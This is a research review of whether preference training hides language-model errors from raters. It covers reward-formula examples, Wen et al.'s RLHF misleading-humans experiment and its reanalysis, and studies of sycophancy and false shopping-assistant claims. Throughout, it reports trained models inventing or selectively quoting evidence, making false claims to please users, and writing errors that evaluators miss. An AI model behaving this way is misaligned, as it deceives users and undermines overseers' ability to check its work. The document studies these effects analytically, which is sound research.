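With citations, though, the errors that raters miss are unlikely to be random. A rater who opens no sources can see that a page range runs backwards, but not that the cited study of night-shift nurses never counted strokes. A reward model that predicts ratings well will learn to miss the same errors. A passage debated in the forum post *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* makes this point, that the best prediction of people's answers includes their systematic errors.

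It is less certain how much of this a reward model can learn from the text alone. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, asked 65 volunteers to compare claims with photographs, with five people judging each claim for up to 20 seconds. They counted a false claim as obvious if at least four of the five caught it, and as elusive if at most two did, or if three did but slowly. For example, calling a cloudy sky "clear and cloudless" is an obvious error, while calling a boat "wooden" is an elusive one. They also sorted the claims into six types by what a viewer has to check, and found nearly the same mix of types among the obvious and elusive errors.

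A rater who looks up references will mark down the invented ones, but a reward model that is given only the text can't learn to do the same unless invented references look different from real ones.

### What training does to the errors

With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result of training has a simple formula, which *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives for both human-preference and correctness rewards:

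new probability of an output = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The formula applies to each prompt separately. A smaller β lets training move the model further from its starting point. If 1/β is 2 and one output's reward is one point higher than another's, the ratio of the first output's probability to the second's grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. An output that the starting model would never produce still has a probability of zero after training.

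Raters reward length, layout and tone as well as accuracy, but training can affect errors even when they aren't the main influence on the reward. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed how much features such as headings and lists counted in a reward model's scores, then trained a small language model on each version. They forecast the results from the covariance between each feature and the change in reward, which measures how far the two rise and fall together among answers to the same prompt. The forecasts got the direction right for all 20 changes for which they were consistent across starting models. Answer length also shifted, although none of the edits targeted it.

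Tone and layout could therefore make the problem worse by influencing approval. If raters prefer confident prose, and such prose tends to contain unsupported claims, training can make those claims more common even if no one rewards the claims themselves.

Wang and colleagues also found that, in training, the response levelled off at about half the size the formula predicted. The formula is a better guide to the direction of change than to its exact amount.

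Suppose that 80% of a model's outputs are clean, 10% contain a conspicuous error that raters notice 80% of the time, and 10% contain a hidden error that they notice 20% of the time. An error costs one point if a rater notices it and nothing otherwise, so the average reward is minus the detection rate. With 1/β = 2, the formula multiplies the old shares as follows:

- Clean outputs: 80% × e⁰ = 80%
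- Conspicuous errors: 10% × e^(−1.6) = 2.0%
- Hidden errors: 10% × e^(−0.4) = 6.7%

These add up to 88.7%, so Z is 0.887. Dividing each by Z gives 90.2% clean outputs, 2.3% conspicuous errors and 7.6% hidden ones. Errors fall from 20% to about 9.8% of outputs, and their average detection rate falls from 50% to about 34%. Undetected errors also fall, from 10% to about 6.5% of outputs.

More training continues the pattern. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that repeating the process k times, each time starting from the latest model, is equivalent in theory to dividing β by k. After two rounds in the example, 5.8% of outputs contain errors and raters miss three quarters of them, so 4.3% of outputs contain undetected errors.

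When the reward depends only on detection and some errors are easier to notice than others, the average detection rate of the remaining errors must fall as 1/β rises. It falls at a rate equal to the variance of their detection rates. If raters missed all errors equally often, the variance would be zero and the average would not change.

However, later reviewers of a text may not miss the same errors as the raters did. For example, an opposing lawyer who opens every source might catch 80% of the errors that raters catch and 80% of those they miss. For that lawyer, training would reduce undetected errors from 4% of outputs to 2%, and the remaining errors would be no harder to detect than before.

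Peer review has the same effect on human errors. Suppose a manuscript has 10 conspicuous errors and 10 hidden ones, and reviewers catch them at the rates in the example. If the author corrects every error the reviewers catch, 2 conspicuous and 8 hidden errors remain, with an average detection rate of 32%, close to the trained model's 34%. A fair comparison between people and models would therefore need errors that had been through the same amount of checking.

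### Filtering and substitution

In the worked example, training removes both conspicuous and inconspicuous errors, but it removes the conspicuous ones faster. The remaining errors therefore become harder to notice on average, although no individual error does.

Training could instead replace conspicuous errors with hidden ones. A model that used to invent references might start citing real papers for claims they don't support. Suppose conspicuous errors fall from 10% to 2% of outputs while hidden errors rise from 10% to 16%. Total errors would fall from 20% to 18%, but undetected errors would rise to 13.2%.

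The same formula can produce this result when the model rarely gets a question right. In the table, the hard question starts with 5% clean outputs, with the same reward and β as before.

| | Conspicuous errors | Hidden errors | All errors | Average detection rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| After filtering | 2.3% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 34% | 6.5% |
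| After substitution | 2% | 16% | 18% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Hard question, before training | 80% | 15% | 95% | 71% | 28% |
| Hard question, after training | 52% | 32% | 84% | 57% | 36% |

Hidden errors more than double on the hard question because training makes an output more likely when it does better than the model's usual output, even if it is wrong. On the easier question, most competing outputs are free of errors, so hidden errors become less likely. The same model can therefore show filtering on easy prompts and substitution on hard ones.

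Detection rates fall under both filtering and substitution, so a lower rate doesn't distinguish them. Researchers would have to give the same prompts to versions of a model from before and after preference training, open every cited source, and count each kind of error per 100 outputs. A fall in hidden errors would point to filtering, and a rise would point to substitution. They could also check whether prompts that produced an invented reference before training produce a sound citation or a misquotation afterward. To test for camouflage, they could plant identical errors in the prose of both versions.

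Pang and colleagues' results look mostly like filtering. They trained models to answer questions about images and rewarded correct answers. For one model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, wrong answers fell from 47% to 19% on questions involving obvious errors and from 67% to 43% on those involving elusive ones. Ten people then judged false sentences from the model's image descriptions and caught 70% of those written before training and 60% of those written after. With only 100 sentences per version, chance could account for some of that drop.

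This training rewarded the model for being correct and didn't use anyone's approval. Errors that people found hard to see were also harder for the model to avoid, even before training. Approval therefore isn't needed to explain why a better model's remaining errors are harder to detect. Pang and colleagues also reversed the effect by penalising wrong answers more heavily on questions that people found difficult. People then caught 77.2% of the false sentences.

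Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Bullshit* that preference training led a shopping assistant to replace honest answers with false or unfounded ones, because good news pleased the customer more. The assistant could see product details, while the customer saw only the price. When a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed that it had the feature in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the assistant had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

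That is strong evidence that approval training can increase hidden errors, but the conditions were extreme. The customer, played by another language model, could not check a claim before rating it. The assistants were also small models from 2023 and 2024.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse raters who see only part of the evidence. In their theory, the rater forms a belief about what happened from what is visible and rates the expected value under that belief. Training then maximises this apparent value, which can differ from the true value in two directions:

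overestimation = apparent value − true value, or 0 if this is negative

underestimation = true value − apparent value, or 0 if this is negative

Lang and colleagues compare a model that maximises apparent value with one that maximises true value. They say the first model shows deceptive inflation if it produces more overestimation on average and looks better to the rater than the second. It shows overjustification if it produces less underestimation but sacrifices true value to keep the rater better informed. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting reporting last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

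Switching from the truly best model to the one that looks best to raters provably increases average overestimation, reduces average underestimation, or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that neither model is best by the other's standard. On average, apparent value minus true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. The switch raises apparent value and lowers true value, so this difference must increase.

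In their two examples, an assistant installs software and the rater reads a log. In the first, the assistant can hide the error messages from a failed installation. If the rater is too trusting of a log without errors, training rewards hiding them. In the second, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the rater is too suspicious when there is no message, training rewards producing a long log that the rater would rather not read.

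A rater who never opens the cited source is in a similar position. For the paragraph on night work, suppose that a supported statement about strokes would be worth 1 to the user, a true statement about blood pressure 0.6, and an unsupported statement about strokes −1. If the rater thinks that a share p of such stroke statements have support, the statement appears to be worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

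This exceeds 0.6 whenever p is above 0.8. About 83% of quotations in medical journals are accurate, so a rater who trusted the model as much as a medical journal would prefer the false sentence about strokes. Training on that preference would be deceptive inflation. The rater's trust would become less justified as the model produced more such sentences, but a rater who never opened a source wouldn't find out.

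A suspicious rater could cause overjustification instead. The model might fill the paragraph with long quotations and page numbers to prove each point. These details would make the paragraph worse for the user but make its errors easier for a later reviewer to find. So only deceptive inflation supports the claim that approval training hides errors.

If every output is either right or wrong and the rater is always certain, average overestimation is the share of outputs that contain undetected errors. But Lang and colleagues compare the trained model with the best possible one, not with the same model before training, so their theorem can't show that training increases undetected errors. The theorem also doesn't apply to the filtering example, where the raters' favourite output is correct.

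### Reasons the effect may be small

Giving a correct answer is often the easiest way for a model to win raters' approval. If the model can produce a correct answer that also reads well, raters have no reason to prefer a wrong one, so training makes errors rarer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats a gap between reward and true quality as something to measure rather than assume.

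Even so, a reward that tracks quality at first may stop doing so after more training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which two ordinary outputs have true quality 0.9 and 0.6 and rewards of 0.62 and 0.48. A third output appears only 2% of the time before training and has a quality of 0.4, but it has the highest reward, 0.64. Under the exponential formula, average quality first rises from 0.74 to about 0.86, then falls towards 0.4 as 1/β grows. Because the bad output's reward is only 0.02 above the best output's, it becomes more likely than the best one only when 1/β reaches about 160, so moderate training helps and only extreme training does harm.

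Developers can also give raters sources and tools. In the filtering example, suppose raters open the sources and catch 70% of the hidden errors instead of 20%. Errors then make up 5.3% of outputs instead of 9.8%. Even if later reviewers still catch only 20% of the hidden errors, undetected errors fall to 2.8%.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the shopping study's team, tested a version of this remedy. When the assistant was trained on ordinary ratings, simulated customers became more satisfied as training went on, but their purchases suited them less. When the customers were shown the outcome of a purchase before rating the assistant, satisfaction and true benefit rose together. In one example, the assistant trained on ordinary ratings falsely described two products as having 8K resolution, while the one trained on ratings given after the outcome correctly reported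 that none did. Raters could similarly open a cited paper before rating a citation, but this takes much longer than reading a simulated outcome.

Automatic citation checks can reward accuracy without human approval, but their effect depends on what they check. A program that only looks up references can catch every invented one but no misquotations. Suppose the conspicuous errors in the example are invented references, which now lose a full point, and the hidden ones are misquotations, which lose nothing. Training then cuts invented references from 10% to 1.5% of outputs, while misquotations rise slightly, to 10.9%. A program that compares each claim with its source would do better, although such checkers still disagree widely. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes the general point that automatic rewards can also have gaps, and that the question is what makes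 a reward trustworthy once training optimises for it.

Rewarding correct final answers can also discourage a model from admitting ignorance. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to decline questions, even unanswerable ones. Evidence is mixed on whether such models invent more facts overall. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found that models trained this way invented facts more often on three benchmarks, but the survey also cites work in which a full training sequence reduced the rate. The models in these comparisons are old by the standards of late 2026.

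Developers can instead train for good conduct directly. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes work at OpenAI that rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas used in training. This makes models less likely to drift towards hidden errors in general, though whoever scores the traits can still miss an unsupported citation.

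Finally, many errors come from earlier training, not from selection for approval. A model may have learned a false claim about the nurses from a web page that misquoted the study. If it repeats the mistake in every answer to a prompt, raters have no better answer to prefer, so preference training doesn't correct it. Such errors can make up a larger share of those that remain as others disappear, but if they were already hard to detect before preference training, that training didn't make them so.

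### Whether this requires an intention to deceive

None of these mechanisms requires a model to want to mislead anyone, since the formula contains only old probabilities and rewards. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that the change in a trait's average level during training follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait visible in the outputs, the change equals the covariance between the trait and how much each output gains or loses in probability. In their simulation, a trait that earned no reward spread if it tended to occur in good outputs and declined if it tended to occur in bad ones. Hidden errors could spread the same way.

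Lang and colleagues use the word "deceptive" in a similarly limited sense. Scott Emmons, a co-author, explains its two conditions in a podcast interview, AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024). The rater must overestimate what happened, and the model's behaviour must look better to the rater than the truly best behaviour would. Neither condition refers to a plan or a motive.

After preference training, the claims that Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant made to customers depended much less on the facts. Its "beliefs", which they estimated from the probabilities it gave to answers on a separate multiple-choice question, did not deteriorate as much. Liang and colleagues describe this as indifference to the truth rather than lying. A liar would systematically claim the opposite of what they believe, whereas the assistant mostly gave good news whatever the facts were.

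If selection alone has made errors harder to notice, a model should make the same kinds of error whether or not it has been told that someone will open the sources. A model that intended to deceive would be more careful when it expected a check.

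## The experiment on misleading answers and its reanalysis

If training on approval hides errors, people should accept more of a model's wrong outputs after training than before. Wen and colleagues tested this with 45 paid evaluators in a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. Three other researchers later found that in the question-answering part of the experiment, the model was given little of the text it was answering questions about, and the reward model was given none of it. With the full text, a newer model learned to answer correctly instead. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about preference training in general. It may be stronger evidence about citations, because people who rate a model's citations often haven't opened the source either.

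### The tasks, the rewards and the evaluators

Wen and colleagues used two small open models. Meta's Llama-2-7B answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY collection, which average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or very roughly 3,700 words. Wen and colleagues reduced each question's four possible answers to the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose between them and wrote a short argument for its choice. The other model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, wrote programs for problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average.

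Both models first learned from examples, 531 answers with arguments for the reading task and 2,148 programs for the programming task. They then went through reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

- A task-specific reward model for the reading task predicted how people had judged similar answers and arguments.
- A general reward model, also for the reading task, learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.
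- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

Wen and colleagues designed the programming reward, which involved no human approval, to imitate hurried reviewers, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

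For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. For programming, they hired 10 students with Python experience. They had dropped 10 candidates from each group for carelessness, cheating or poor accuracy, including some who accepted any argument the model produced. The remaining evaluators were probably more careful than ordinary raters.

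Evaluators in the reading task had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage, so the evaluators had to search for the relevant part, as a hurried reviewer does with a cited paper. Evaluators in the programming task had 10 minutes and could write tests and run the program. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts ($3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task). They didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and none of them saw the same question twice.

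### Approval rose and accuracy did not

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

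Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. It fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators gave the wrong verdict on 58.5% of outputs after training, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible people can't explain the increase. The evaluators also tried at least as hard with the trained version. They used the full three minutes for both versions in the reading task, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained version's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

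The last column of the table covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so training can't have caused the rise by correcting the easier questions. That leaves about 100 questions in each setting. If each output received one verdict, a 24-point rise has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The restriction is more useful in the reading task, where each question had only one wrong option. When both versions were wrong, they had chosen the same answer, and only their arguments differed. Evaluators also had the same passage and time limit, so this comparison is close to a test for camouflage. It isn't a pure test, because the arguments contain errors of their own, such as invented quotations. In programming, two wrong programs can fail in very different ways, so evaluators may have accepted more wrong programs because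 the errors themselves were subtler.

### Lost discrimination or readiness to accept

Evaluators might accept more wrong outputs because they can no longer tell them from right ones (a lower d′), or because they have become readier to accept anything (a higher criterion). Evaluators who had merely become readier to accept would also have accepted more of the right outputs, and the other published figures allow a rough check:

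change in right outputs accepted = ½ × (change in approval − change in wrong verdicts + change in correctness)

Each term is a number of outputs per 100. For the general reward model, evaluators accepted ½ × (9.4 − 7.4 − 1.8) = 0.1 more correct outputs, so 9.3 of the 9.4 extra outputs they accepted were wrong. Wen and colleagues don't give exact changes in correctness for the other two settings, but the changes were small. If they were zero, practically all of the 14.3 extra programs accepted were wrong, and with the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and about 5 fewer right ones.

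This looks much more like evaluators becoming worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones than like evaluators becoming more lenient overall. Still, each setting had only 250 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and Wen and colleagues counted only the top two ratings as acceptance. A change from 50% to 75% therefore counts the same as a change from 0% to 100%. Some of the change was large, however, because evaluators gave more of the wrong arguments in the reading task a confidence of 100% after the model was trained.

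### More convincing evidence for wrong answers

The reading task comes closest to citation because the model supported its answers with purported quotations from the passage. Wen and colleagues report that the model invented evidence both before and after training. This evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer before training, and evaluators found it more convincing afterward.

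In one story, a doctor examines an alien called Parks without becoming suspicious, because Parks's species has almost the same anatomy as humans. Both before and after training, the model wrongly answered that Parks had a strong disguise. Before training, it quoted the doctor as saying "You're a human being at all", and an evaluator rejected the argument. After training, it produced a fluent scene in which the doctor pats Parks on the back and pronounces Parks healthy. An evaluator accepted this because the evidence "directly states" that the disguise was good, although the quotation doesn't mention a disguise. Both quotations contain the phrase "fine, strapping a specimen of a healthy human being", so part of the supposedly invented evidence probably comes from the story.

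The main example of invented statistics is also partly genuine. The question was about redirecting money to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The trained model wrongly answered that this would give publishers more funds, and offered two quotations full of figures. In one, two researchers estimate that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one. Apart from small slips, this quotation is the opening of a chapter in a published book on open access, and the chapter was apparently the passage the evaluator had to read. The other quotation, about Australia, isn't in the chapter, which reports a different Australian result.

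The genuine quotation does not support the model's answer either, because a gain to the economy is not a gain to publishers. Citing it for that answer is a quotation error, while the Australian quotation is a fabrication. Anyone who looked for the genuine quotation would have found it and might then have trusted the fabricated one. The evaluator commented that the "statement and statistics in the article" showed the answer was correct.

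Wen and colleagues also give examples of the model quoting real lines selectively. One question asked whether characters called the Belphins are robots or aliens. They are robots, but the model chose aliens both before and after training. Before training, it quoted a character saying that everybody is happy, which an evaluator dismissed as irrelevant. After training, it quoted "We come from beyond the stars", and an evaluator agreed. Searching for the exact words wouldn't expose this error, because the line is real and the evaluator had to know more of the story.

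These examples are hand-picked. Wen and colleagues don't report how often each version invented or misused a quotation, so we can't tell whether bad evidence became more common or only more convincing.

Training changed the wrong programs in a similar way. Evaluators usually wrote three to five tests, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of them. A more serious error can be harder to notice than a milder one. In one case, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the official tests, but caught the earlier version's program, which passed 58.3%. The earlier program had a clearly separate function that made its mistake easy to find. On average, wrong programs had fewer such functions and more tangled logic after training.

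Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. In earlier work, a similar probe had scored 99.3%, where guessing would score 50%, on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. On Wen and colleagues' trained model, the probe did little better than guessing. This result would be expected if the model had no hidden plan to deceive, but the probe could also have been measuring the wrong thing.

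### Training on true correctness

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models with a reward for truly correct outputs, and evaluators again judged outputs, this time for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than with the other rewards. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't seem to cause the effect.

In the reading task, however, this control rewarded the model only for choosing the correct answer, which also removed any incentive to argue well. The model's arguments remained unconvincing, and evaluators often answered "unsure", which counted as not accepting. The lower acceptance rate could therefore come from rewarding correctness or from not rewarding persuasion. A better control would have rewarded good arguments, but only for correct answers. The programming control is easier to interpret because there was no separate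 argument to reward, and evaluators there became more confident and better calibrated.

### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) wanted to build on the experiment and began by rerunning its code. They posted their findings, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 and presented them at ICLR in 2026.

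They reran the reading task with the general reward model and at first saw the same pattern as Wen and colleagues, with the reward rising during training while accuracy slipped. But each trained model answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, A for some models and B for others. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released answered B 88.5% of the time.

The cause seemed to be how the code prepared the passages. It cut each one off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2 accepts up to 4,096. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged them insufficient to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. A model that guessed on those questions and answered all the others correctly would get only about 56% right. Accuracy therefore had little room to improve, whatever reward was used in training.

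The reward models received even less information, with only the question, the two options and the argument, and none of the passage. They couldn't check whether an answer was correct, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right.

Chandna and colleagues write that the paper never mentions these conditions. That is slightly unfair about the reward models, because a table in the paper's appendix lists the inputs for each stage of training and leaves out the passage. But the table also leaves it out for the model being trained, which did see part of the passage, so most readers would probably have assumed the table was abbreviated.

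Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passages to both the reward model and the model in training. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, had the model reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. This time, accuracy rose to about 70% as the reward increased.

Their post reports this improvement as a rise in accuracy from 36% to 70% in one place and from 49% to 72% in another. Guessing would give 50%, and Chandna and colleagues mention that the model sometimes ran out of space before it chose an answer, so the 36% probably includes many unfinished answers that were counted as wrong. If so, part of the larger gain came from the model learning to finish its answers. Both final figures are about 20 points above guessing.

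### What the reanalysis leaves open

The new instructions also describe a program that marks whether each quotation matches the passage word for word, and they tell the reward model not to trust quotations that don't match. This change alone could discourage invented quotations, but it wouldn't catch a real line that the model used misleadingly, such as the one about the Belphins.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues removed it again but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the full passages had helped a great deal. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern must also have depended on the older model or the older instructions. This conflicts with their summary, where they attribute the pattern entirely to the missing text.

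Chandna and colleagues were also looking for something narrower than Wen and colleagues' main result. They counted training as having gone wrong if the reward rose and accuracy fell. In the original experiment, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, and the striking change was that evaluators accepted more wrong answers. A model that keeps guessing while its arguments improve could still mislead people. Testing this would require new human evaluators, and Chandna and colleagues didn't recruit any. Their reanalysis therefore casts doubt on the explanation for why evaluators accepted more wrong answers, but not on the finding itself.

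Chandna and colleagues retrained a model in only one of the three settings, partly because each run took eight expensive processors about three days. The task-specific reward model also scored answers without seeing the passage, so the setting that used it is unlikely to be any sounder. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result therefore holds up best, though its reward came from two easy tests rather than human approval.

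### The authors' reply and its bearing on citations

In a reply published with the LessWrong post, Wen and colleagues defend the reward models' flaws as part of the design. They argue that real raters don't have time to check a long source for every answer, and that a reward model without the passage imitates such a rater. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they never instructed the models to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception.

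This defence of the paper is only partly convincing. The paper describes its training as standard and doesn't say that it withheld the passages to imitate hurried raters. Its own evaluators did see the passage, for three minutes. Wen and colleagues also point to earlier studies in which the judges couldn't read the passage. But Chandna and colleagues note that in one of these studies judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or a debate between two sides. Even if cutting inputs short is common, a model that hasn't seen the relevant text can't learn to answer from it.

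The reply is much stronger when applied to citations, because conditions that look like bugs in a reading test are ordinary when a model cites from memory and nobody checks. A rater who judges the paragraph on night work without opening the study of nurses has the same information as the reward model, which is the claim and whatever support the writer offers. A chatbot that writes the paragraph from memory is also in much the same position as the model in training. It may have retained the study's title and part of the abstract, but not what the researchers measured, so it can't reliably get the claim right, and the rater can't tell whether it did.

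The comparison has limits. Wen and colleagues' model had to pick one of two answers, while a chatbot can leave out a claim or express uncertainty, at least if raters don't penalize this. Chatbots that search the web can also open the cited study. If the rater or reward model also has access to it, Chandna and colleagues' run with full passages is the better comparison, and it suggests that training will then improve accuracy.

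Many chatbots now fall between these two cases, because the model can open the source but the rater often doesn't. Neither experiment covers this. Chandna and colleagues gave the full passages to the model and the reward model at the same time, so we don't know which of them needed the text more. We would learn more about citations from a run in which only the model could read the passage than from either existing run.

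### Later studies and the missing comparison with people

Apparently nobody has repeated the experiment with new human evaluators. The nearest later work is a study of shopping assistants by Liang and colleagues, who measured four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). After preference training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, a 48% increase, and all four became more common in the shopping task. Paltering resembles selective quotation, so its increase supports part of Wen and colleagues' account. But another language model played the customer, so the study doesn't show that people miss more errors.

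Even a successful replication would only compare a model with an earlier version of itself. None of Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged an answer argued by a person. They accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers from the model trained with the general reward model, but we don't know what share they would have accepted if a person had argued for the same answers. If that share were 80%, the model's errors would be easier to detect than the person's, even though training had made them harder to detect than before.

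Researchers could run this comparison with fairly little extra work, because the training data for the task-specific reward model already include arguments written by people. Evaluators could judge human and model arguments for the same wrong answers, with the same passages and the same three-minute limit.

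## Other evidence on how readers judge trained models

Wen and colleagues had people judge the same models before and after preference training. Most related studies cover only part of the argument, such as what raters reward, whether readers notice bad citations, or what a model learns about its grader. Many are larger or newer, but few isolate preference training, so bigger models, harder questions, better prose or people's general trust in machines could explain some of their results.

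### Confident and agreeable answers

People seem to find fewer factual errors in answers that sound confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five language models hidden instructions to write in a particular style, such as cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked a sample of about 300 answers more carefully themselves. The last column of the table is the rate at which crowdworkers marked errors divided by the researchers' rate, which assumes that every answer the crowdworkers marked was wrong.

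| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, researchers' check | Answers with factual errors, crowdworkers' check | Share of errors caught, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 4.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% | 57% |
| Authoritative | 24.6% | 2.2% | 9% |
| Simple language | 25.0% | 5.1% | 20% |
| Complex language | 18.6% | 4.4% | 24% |

An authoritative tone seems to make errors much harder to detect here, but the evidence is thin. The researchers' percentages correspond to only about 14 wrong answers in the authoritative sample and 6 in the cautious one. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so their errors may have been of a different kind.

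Crowdworkers marked more errors in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers. The crowdworkers may have taken hesitation as a sign of error, which would mean that their criterion for marking errors changed, not their ability to tell right from wrong. Complex language barely changed the share of errors caught, so sounding certain seems to matter more.

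Other crowdworkers scored the answers for overall quality, and more assertive answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). Training on such scores could therefore make a model more assertive, but Hosking and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that it does. Answers from Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models' answers with the same quality score. The clearest contrast was with Command 52B, but that model is four times as large, comes from another company, and was also trained on preference scores, though by a different method.

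Raters may also reward answers that agree with them. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people had preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

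In that paper, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote answers that either agreed with the user or corrected the mistake. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred the agreeable answer to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it still preferred the agreeable answer for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access mostly preferred the explained correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder.

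The researchers deliberately favored the agreeable answers by picking each as the best of 4,096 attempts. The bare corrections also gave no details, so the 95% partly reflects a preference for fuller answers. Some forms of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

A newer analysis takes into account that agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade tens of thousands of answers from three sets of human comparisons. Each figure in the table is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

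| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In most pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. Where they differed, raters modestly preferred the more agreeable one, and much of that preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters don't simply like flattery. They add that a model could still learn from those claims that agreement is rewarded, and then agree with false claims too.

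The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid. Wen and colleagues trained their general reward model on votes from that site. Raters in Community Alignment, who were sampled from five countries, slightly preferred disagreement in the same situation. The same training method could therefore produce more or less sycophancy depending on the raters.

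Sycophancy can also increase without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model on an automated judge's scores. Telling the judge to value qualities such as supportiveness, instead of playing them down, made a difference of only about 3 points in sycophancy, even though they had chosen qualities likely to affect it.

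### Whether readers prefer answers with worse citations

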